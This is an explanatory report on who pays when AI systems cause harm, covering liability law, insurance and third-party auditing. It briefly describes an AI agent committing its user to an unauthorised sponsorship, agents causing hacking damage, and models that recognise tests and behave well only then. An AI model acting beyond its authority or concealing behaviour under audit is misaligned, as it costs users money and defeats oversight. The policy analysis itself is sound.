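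As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme does nothing unless courts first hold a developer liable. How often they will do so is far from clear.

### What courts have decided so far

The travel agency has a close precedent in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The passenger sued only the deployer, the company he had dealt with and the easiest to find.

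Victims of more serious harm have sued developers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The court let a product liability claim go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. Under product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so no jury decided it. Families in a related Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, also sued Google as the provider of the technology, according to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026). Claims like theirs could make a firm pay for harm from a product it supplied but did not run.

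Users can end up paying for what their AI agents do. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship he had not authorised, costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). After the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao proposes that courts use the log of the user's and agent's actions to find where the agent departed from its task. An employer is generally not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing personal business, and Yao applies a similar idea to agents that drift from their instructions, which would shift blame from the user towards the developer. When a user and an agent plan something together, responsibility would depend on who controlled what and who relied on whose expertise. This approach gives courts a concrete question to answer,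 but the log is often held by a company that might lose the case because of it.

Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted on its own. The statute doesn't settle how those companies should divide the cost of the harm among themselves.

### Relative fault in Colorado, joint liability in Europe

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), it divides liability between developers and deployers based on their relative fault. The rule applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as hiring.

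This resembles the negligence rule in the filter example, and it can give both firms a reason to be careful if courts can identify each one's mistakes. But in the earlier case of the rejected job applicant, the court might have evidence only about the employer and would then tend to blame it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that the firm was careless. If two or more firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them (joint and several liability), and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. If a small deployer can't pay but the developer can, the victim can still recover full compensation from the developer, which gives the developer a reason to choose its customers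 more carefully.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the customer who lost her holiday money. However, a firm that substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the changed product, so the directive can apply to that firm too.

### A shield for developers, and the bills against it

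The White House has proposed protecting developers instead. Its legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Mondaq compares this with the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and notes that states would keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud. It was therefore unclear how far the protection for developers would extend.

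The developer can often prevent misuse more cheaply than users can, and a liability shield that reduced its expected losses would give it a reason to loosen its filter, as in the earlier example. A shield would make sense if users alone could prevent misuse.

By October the administration was emphasising existing liability law as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks supported holding developers financially responsible. Developers could be shielded from penalties for their users' crimes and still be liable for their own failures. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the government to rely on, and that courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be.

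Several members of Congress have proposed new liability rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let victims sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could face claims for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. Victims could therefore still pursue the deployer when the developer can't be sued or can't pay, but a deployer with a solvent developer behind it would have less reason to take care.

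The AI Agent Accountability Act responds to this year's hacking incidents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, had introduced it by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Each party would answer for its own conduct, much as in the negligence example. The words "had reason to know" would also make it riskier for a developer to avoid testing.

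On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents (Semafor, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The draft aims to make it easier for victims to sue (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). The framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published the same day relies instead on safety standards, testing and audits, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* mentions no liability rule in it.

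The broadest proposal is a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable and would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if another firm had altered the model. Open-weight developers often lack a reason to test before release, and this rule would give them one. The bill would also exempt deployers and users, so liability would give a deployer no reason to prevent a disaster, even if it could do so at little expense.

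| Measure | What the developer would answer for | What the deployer or user would answer for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Its share of fault in certain discrimination claims | The deployer's own share of fault | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Damage from a defective product, careless or not | The same, if the firm counts as the product's maker | Applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
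| White House framework | No state penalties for others' unlawful use | Their own unlawful use | Proposal of March 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties | Misuse and unauthorised changes | Senate bill, not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Senate bill, not passed |
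| New Jersey's A5607 | Injury to users, careless or not | Possibly the same, for any business that offers a chatbot | In committee in November 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | All catastrophic harm from its model | Nothing | Model text, not introduced as law |

By mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, including these proposals, and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The September hearing had ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

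New Jersey's bill could affect the travel agency most directly. The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) points out that the bill covers anyone who makes a chatbot available, with no exception for customer service. The agency could therefore be strictly liable for a fault in a model it can't inspect. As of 10 November, neither house of the legislature had passed the bill.

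### Where jurors put the blame

In an American trial, a jury often decides what percentage of the fault each party bears, and many rules depend on that percentage. A juror who sympathises with the victim could adjust the percentage to get the victim a better result. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this happens when generative AI is involved.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents: a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that the law can't hold an AI at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally,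 the researchers explained two legal rules for converting fault into payments, and participants divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

At the first stage, 36% of the participants who passed the checks in both cases put some blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they often didn't give it all to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of it went to the victim or the user. Participants may have simply scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or user received more than that would explain.

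One participant's judgement shows what this can cost a victim. The participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30% even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned. On a loss of $100,000, the victim could now claim $75,000 instead of $90,000. If each defendant owed only its own share and the user had no money, the victim would receive $30,000. With joint and several liability, the victim could recover the full $75,000 from the deployer.

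The third stage tested four rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the damages. The table shows how much more often participants who had learned each rule ended on the side of the threshold that helps the victim, compared with participants who had learned rules without thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
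| Joint and several liability | A deployer at fault by 1% or more can owe everything except the victim's share | +0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim at 50% or more gets nothing | +4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Modified joint and several liability | A deployer at 51% or more can owe everything except the victim's share | +6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |

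None of the four effects was statistically significant alone. Combined, they came to 3.9 points, which was just significant. Participants crossed a threshold in 10 of 258 judgements after learning one of these rules, and in 3 of 131 when they had not. Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that the deployer had told the user the data would be safe, which the case description did not mention. None of those who explained a crossing mentioned the rule or the money.

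Nguyen and colleagues recommend making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, and conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault under such a rule. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make exceptions of this kind for some pollution cases. The rule would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. They acknowledge that it could burden small firms.

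The experiment only partly supports the conclusion. The intervals are wide enough to include effects of up to 15 points, and few participants were close to some of the thresholds. In the contributory negligence test, for example, only 23% of the judgements were in the range where a juror might be tempted to adjust the figure. Participants decided alone and were not told that the user might be unable to pay. Real jurors discuss the case and may guess that a company is richer than a private individual, which could strengthen the temptation to adjust the figure.

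The scenarios also treated the company behind the AI as a single party, so the study doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle that division by contract. A large airline might negotiate fair terms, but the travel agency has already accepted terms that make it bear the loss.

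## What insurers cover and what they require in return

The travel agency can't make the developer share its losses, but it can pay an insurer to cover them. Because the insurer then pays for the chatbot's bad advice, it has more reason to want good advice and the agency has less. Whether insurance makes the chatbot safer depends on which effect is stronger.

### How a premium changes the agency's choices

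In the earlier visa example, wrong advice could cost the agency $1 million, and spending $5,000 a year on care cut the yearly chance of the accident from 5% to 2%. An insurer would first assess what the chatbot does, how many customers rely on it and how staff catch errors. It would then estimate the chance of a claim, set a premium and write conditions, such as a human check on visa answers. Suppose it charges the expected loss plus 25% for its costs and profit.

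| Policy | Agency's spending on care | Premium | Average loss the agency still bears | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Full cover, insurer checks the agency's care | $5,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Full cover, insurer can't check | $0 | $62,500 | $0 | $62,500 |
| $200,000 deductible, insurer can't check | $5,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $29,000 |
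| $500,000 limit, insurer can't check | $5,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 | $27,500 |

If the insurer can check whether the agency takes care, spending $5,000 on care lowers the agency's premium by $37,500, so the agency does it. The agency pays $5,000 a year more than it would without insurance, but it no longer risks a $1 million loss that could put it out of business.

If the insurer can't check how much care the agency takes, the premium is the same whatever the agency does, so the agency spends nothing on care. The insurer expects this moral hazard and charges $62,500, and at that price the agency would probably go without cover.

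A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the agency pays itself. Care reduces the chance of paying it by three percentage points, so spending $5,000 on care is worthwhile if the deductible is above about $167,000. A limit is the most the insurer will pay. The agency bears any loss above it, which also gives it a reason to take care. An exclusion leaves the agency with all of a particular risk, such as the risk from visa advice that no employee has read.

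In this example, insurance makes the agency no more careful than it was without cover. Insurance could make the agency more careful if it had only $100,000. Without cover, such an agency would not spend the $5,000 on care, because doing so would reduce its own expected loss by only $3,000. If the law required it to buy full cover from an insurer that checked whether it was taking care, it would take care to get the lower premium.

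Trout (2025) generalises this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that insurance reduces harm only if firms were already careless for another reason, such as a shortage of assets or overconfident managers, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but also lists ways insurance can fail to reduce harm. Insurers put more effort into large policies than small ones, so the travel agency would probably get a standard form. An insurer can also cut its costs by helping a client avoid liability instead of harm. Trout cites research in which cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information.

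### What the new policy forms remove

Most American insurers use standard wording written by ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. Commercial general liability insurance, which many businesses carry, pays when a firm injures someone, damages property or causes a "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional forms that remove some of this cover when generative AI is involved (Insurance Journal, 2026).

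| Form | Insurance it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The agency's chatbot fits that definition, so if it falsely told customers that a hotel was under investigation for fraud, either of the first two forms could leave the agency without coverage for the hotel's defamation claim.

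The forms matter less for a wrong refund answer, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. The agency would instead claim under its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for such policies, which bars claims arising from any use of AI.

Nobody has published a count of the insurers that use the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many had adopted them. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith predicted in Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his company, Testudo, sells cover for the gap the forms leave. AIG and Chubb can use the forms, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, but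 an insurer can have a form available without attaching it to customers' policies.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients to avoid any insurer that excluded AI. For now, many ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category, which leaves insurers and customers to argue over coverage after a loss.

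An exclusion should make the agency more careful, because the agency bears the loss again, but only if it notices the exclusion. aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, points out that the exclusion may appear in the fine print of a renewed policy. An agency that misses it will behave as if it were insured and then have to pay for an accident out of its own funds.

### Specialist cover and its limits

A smaller group of insurers sells policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, backs several start-ups. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a $50 million product from AIUC, which ties cover to an audit against its own standard, and one from Armilla with a $25 million limit. Testudo aimed its policy at firms that use other companies' models. Independent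 Agent reported before the launch that the policy would not require lengthy audits or cover developers or firms that modify models.

These limits are small compared with what the largest developers could owe. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that potential liabilities run to tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from high estimates, but a $50 million policy would cover only 0.5% of even a $10 billion loss. Lewin-Smith said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

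Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might cover a developer's catastrophic risks for a few hundred million dollars, but probably not for much more than $500 million. The yearly premium would be 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, so a $300 million policy at 8% would cost $24 million a year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

Insurance coverage also doesn't match the AI incidents that occur. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material such as product pages. Insurers claimed that seven products covered model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, but a companion study of 3,054 public incidents found no cases of it. Only three products were said to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Public records may miss failures that are hard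 to notice, such as drift, and a product page doesn't determine what an insurer will pay.

### Whether insurers' conditions have changed anything

Some policies set conditions. According to aicentral, QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. Such a condition could lead a firm to improve its practices, or it could select firms that already complied. No published study appears to show that an insurer's conditions changed an AI company's safety practices. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any specialist AI insurance product, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years.

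The case for insurance therefore rests on other industries. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) points to Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products, and to the crash ratings that insurers developed for cars. All three authors have ties to AIUC, and they chose successful examples. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, standard. Riedenstein does not measure the insurers' influence separately from that of the cyberattacks.

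The studies that Trout cites are mixed on whether insurance reduces risk. Safer American drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them, and they became 30% safer still once it did. That finding separates selection from a change in behaviour, and evidence of this kind is lacking for AI. Another study of car insurance found strong evidence of moral hazard. Insurance against frequent, small pollution sometimes increased pollution, while insurance against severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced it.

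Insurance can also discourage firms from recording problems. David Sacks, who sits on a new White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors over a safety issue that staff had reported internally. This would give directors a reason to fix the issue but also to discourage written reports, much as the threat of a lawsuit can discourage testing.

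### When every customer has the same accident

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, and more than 35 less than once in a thousand years. Premiums of $25,000 per agency bring in $25 million, so a reserve of about $10 million is enough for almost any year.

Now suppose that all the agencies use the same model and that the accident happens only when the developer releases a faulty update. Each agency's risk is still 2%, and the average yearly loss is still $20 million. But in 49 years out of 50 the insurer has no claims, and in the remaining year it has 1,000 claims and owes $1 billion. It would need $975 million on top of its premiums. If investors want 10% a year for tying up that money, each agency must pay an extra $97,500 a year to insure an average loss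 of $20,000.

Insurers rely on some customers having a good year while others have a bad one. Adding customers steadies an insurer's results if their accidents are unrelated, but increases its losses in the worst year if the accidents share a cause. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

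A model failure, like a hurricane, can cause many claims at once. Insurers already cover hurricanes, but Leung and colleagues argue that a model failure is harder to insure because it has no outside trigger, such as a named storm, and no obvious scale of severity. Investors therefore can't easily agree on when a catastrophe bond, which pays insurers after a defined disaster, should pay out. None of the products Leung and colleagues examined covered linked losses across many customers.

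*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges the danger low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but expects that to change quickly as firms depend on fewer model providers. Exclusions protect the insurer, but they would leave all the agencies uninsured at once if the model failed. An insurer could instead cap its total exposure to each developer's model. Agencies could also keep a second model ready, though they would have to pay to test both.

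### Nuclear power as a precedent

American nuclear operators must carry two layers of insurance. According to *Nuclear Liability*, a pool called American Nuclear Insurers covers the first $500 million of damage. Beyond that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors, the second layer can provide up to about $15 billion. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the pool would pay $500 million and the operators would owe about $47 million per reactor.

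The first layer also gives operators an incentive to operate safely. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium based on what the inspectors find. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the limit.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have to insure against catastrophes, and they alone would be liable, up to a cap, whether or not they were careless. In his later paper, Trout argues that a requirement covering many firms and ordinary accidents, with limits of about $100 million, would achieve little because the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries and insurers would exclude the worst risks.

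Trout would require a few developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and would not let them buy it from their own subsidiaries. Since no insurer would sell this cover alone, he expects the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. As under Friedman's shared liability, each member would gain from the others' safety. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to form a pool, as it did for nuclear power. Trout thinks a mutual would invest more in safety than a forced pool.

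The nuclear comparison has limits. Five developers would owe $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide, and so small a group would do little to spread risk. A federal regulator also licenses and inspects reactors, so the industry's safety record doesn't show what insurers could achieve alone. Making developers solely liable also gives deployers no reason to help prevent harm, a drawback shared by the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

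### If the government pays for the worst losses

Some people in the industry want the government to cover losses that are too large for private insurers. Trout (2024) notes that the government already does this in some form for terrorism and nuclear power. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme modelled on the nuclear law. Government cover would compensate victims when a bankrupt developer couldn't, and private insurers could offer more cover if the government limited their losses in the worst years.

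The objection to a government backstop is that it brings back moral hazard. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle linked losses and rate a government backstop highest for moral hazard. In the earlier catastrophe example, a developer with $800 billion spent about $1.8 billion on safety because it could lose everything. If the government paid all losses above $100 billion, the developer would spend nothing, and the catastrophe would be almost three times as likely. As with Friedman's scheme, the developer would still spend the $1.8 billion if outside money arrived only after its own had run out.

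Charging a fee doesn't solve the problem if the fee ignores safety. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from schemes like the US oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. If the government could charge developers the expected cost of the losses it covers for them, the developer in the example would spend $6.1 billion on safety, the best amount for society as a whole. But to set that charge, the government would have to work out how much each safety measure reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

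Refusing to create a government backstop doesn't remove the moral hazard either, because developers who expect a rescue after a disaster already have some of the protection without paying for it. Trout therefore suggests that the government openly act as insurer of last resort, charge risk-based premiums and spend them on safety.

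## Audits, and who pays the auditor

An insurer that charges developers according to their risk needs someone to measure that risk. Few people would trust developers to measure their own, so the job falls to outside auditors. In most markets, however, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report few problems.

### Why a paid auditor leans towards approval

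Suppose the developer behind the travel agency's chatbot pays an auditor $200,000 to check its model. Proper tests would cost the auditor $150,000 and reveal a serious fault. If the auditor reported the fault, the developer would hire somebody else next year, and the auditor would lose future business worth $250,000. If the auditor skipped the tests and approved the model, it would save $150,000 and keep the client, so a false report is worth $400,000 to it.

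Four measures could change this calculation. An outside body could assign auditors at random, so that the developer can't replace a strict one. A common pool could pay each auditor a fixed fee. A second team could repeat some of the tests to catch false reports. Courts or regulators could make the auditor pay a penalty for a report that turns out to be false. The table shows the smallest penalty that makes an honest report at least as profitable as a false one.

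| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Gain from a false report | Penalty needed if 5% of false reports come to light | Penalty needed if 20% come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $400,000 | $8 million | $2 million |
| An outside body, with a fixed fee from a pool | $150,000 | $3 million | $750,000 |

If the auditor has only $1 million to lose, counting its assets and its licence, no penalty can deter it from lying unless an outside party assigns its audits and its work is checked often. As with developers, liability cannot take more from an auditor than it has. An auditor that fears lawsuits may also protect itself by testing less and filling its report with caveats.

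There is evidence for this bias in finance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

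### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the repairs in Gujarat, an Indian state with heavy industrial pollution. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

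The experiment covered 473 plants and ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
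- In the second year, the pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year. The last two rows count readings of particulates, a form of air pollution, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented figure.

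| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as above the particulate limit, while 59% were above it in the repeat readings. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they were less likely to report a plant as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

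About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed.

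The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half the limit. So a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report.

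The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so that step had no control group. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the reform didn't change that. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over time. They estimate a benefit of about $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

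### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises whenever a developer hires its own evaluator, and the finding that certificates and the threat of losing them weren't enough applies there too. A low price may also be a useful warning sign. If AI auditors sell reports for less than the tests would cost, customers should doubt that anyone ran the tests.

The repeat readings are harder to copy for foundation models. A laboratory can measure the particulates in a chimney, and the law sets a limit for them. There is no agreed unit for a model's willingness to help a fraudster, so two honest auditors may reach different conclusions, and a regulator can't easily tell leniency from a difference in judgement. A second team could still rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of the model. This would show whether the auditor reported its results truthfully, but not whether it chose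 good tests. It would also miss bad behaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved well both times.

Gujarat also had many auditors and hundreds of plants, while only a few companies build the most capable models and few organisations can test them. Random assignment does little when there are only three auditors to choose from. Each new team must learn how the developer works and needs access to secrets that could leak. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in markets where getting to know a client is expensive. They add that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be honest in a concentrated market, though they think recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight. A neutral second team may also be hard to find because many testing organisations have ties to the developers.

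Accurate reports also need to reach someone with some power over the audited company. The Gujarat regulator could shut a factory down. If an AI audit goes only to the developer that ordered it, the developer learns something but faces no new pressure to act.

### Letting developers choose their regulator

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious use of private inspectors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Their scheme has three kinds of participant:

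1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve them.
2. Private regulators write detailed rules, build testing tools and supervise the firms that sign up with them.
3. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

A private regulator has more authority than an auditor because it sets requirements as well as checking that they are met. It may also be able to hire better engineers than a government agency can, and it has a commercial reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests. The government's rules concern results, so it doesn't need to rewrite them whenever the technology changes.

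Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose one licensed regulator requires tests that cost $10 million a year and another requires tests that cost $2 million. A developer that bears little of the harm from its models would prefer the second, and the first would have to relax its rules or lose its clients. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government prevent this by checking the regulators' results and withdrawing licences.

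Judging regulators by their clients' outcomes works best for common harms. If one regulator's clients give wrong refund advice twice as often as another's, a sample of chat logs will show it. Outcomes are less useful for comparing the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of a strict regulator's clients has a 0.14% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, each of a lax regulator's clients has a 0.71% risk, and each regulator supervises five developers for ten years. The strict regulator has a 93% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has a 70% chance. The government would learn which regulator was lax only after a disaster, if at all.

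How the government pays the regulators matters too. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the regulators' effort and regulators would have less reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds they missed something they should have caught. Like the accuracy pay in Gujarat, this scheme depends on somebody repeating the checks.

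### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above it. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can apply for state recognition as an independent verification organisation.

California's SB 813 doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or hire a verification organisation, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that audits are compulsory. The state licenses private inspectors, as in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, but doesn't include the scheme's requirement to buy their services.

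From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to sell or conduct certain audits in California without registering. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined these audits as checks on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The enacted wording shifts the focus from the model to the company's procedures, and a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

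The independence rules appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

- An auditor can't audit a firm if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It can't evaluate its own work, such as a system it designed or operated for the firm.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the firm while they are taking part in the audit.
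- It can't assign anybody who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the firm in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the firm for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day the audit ends, so the hope of a well-paid position can still encourage a lenient report.

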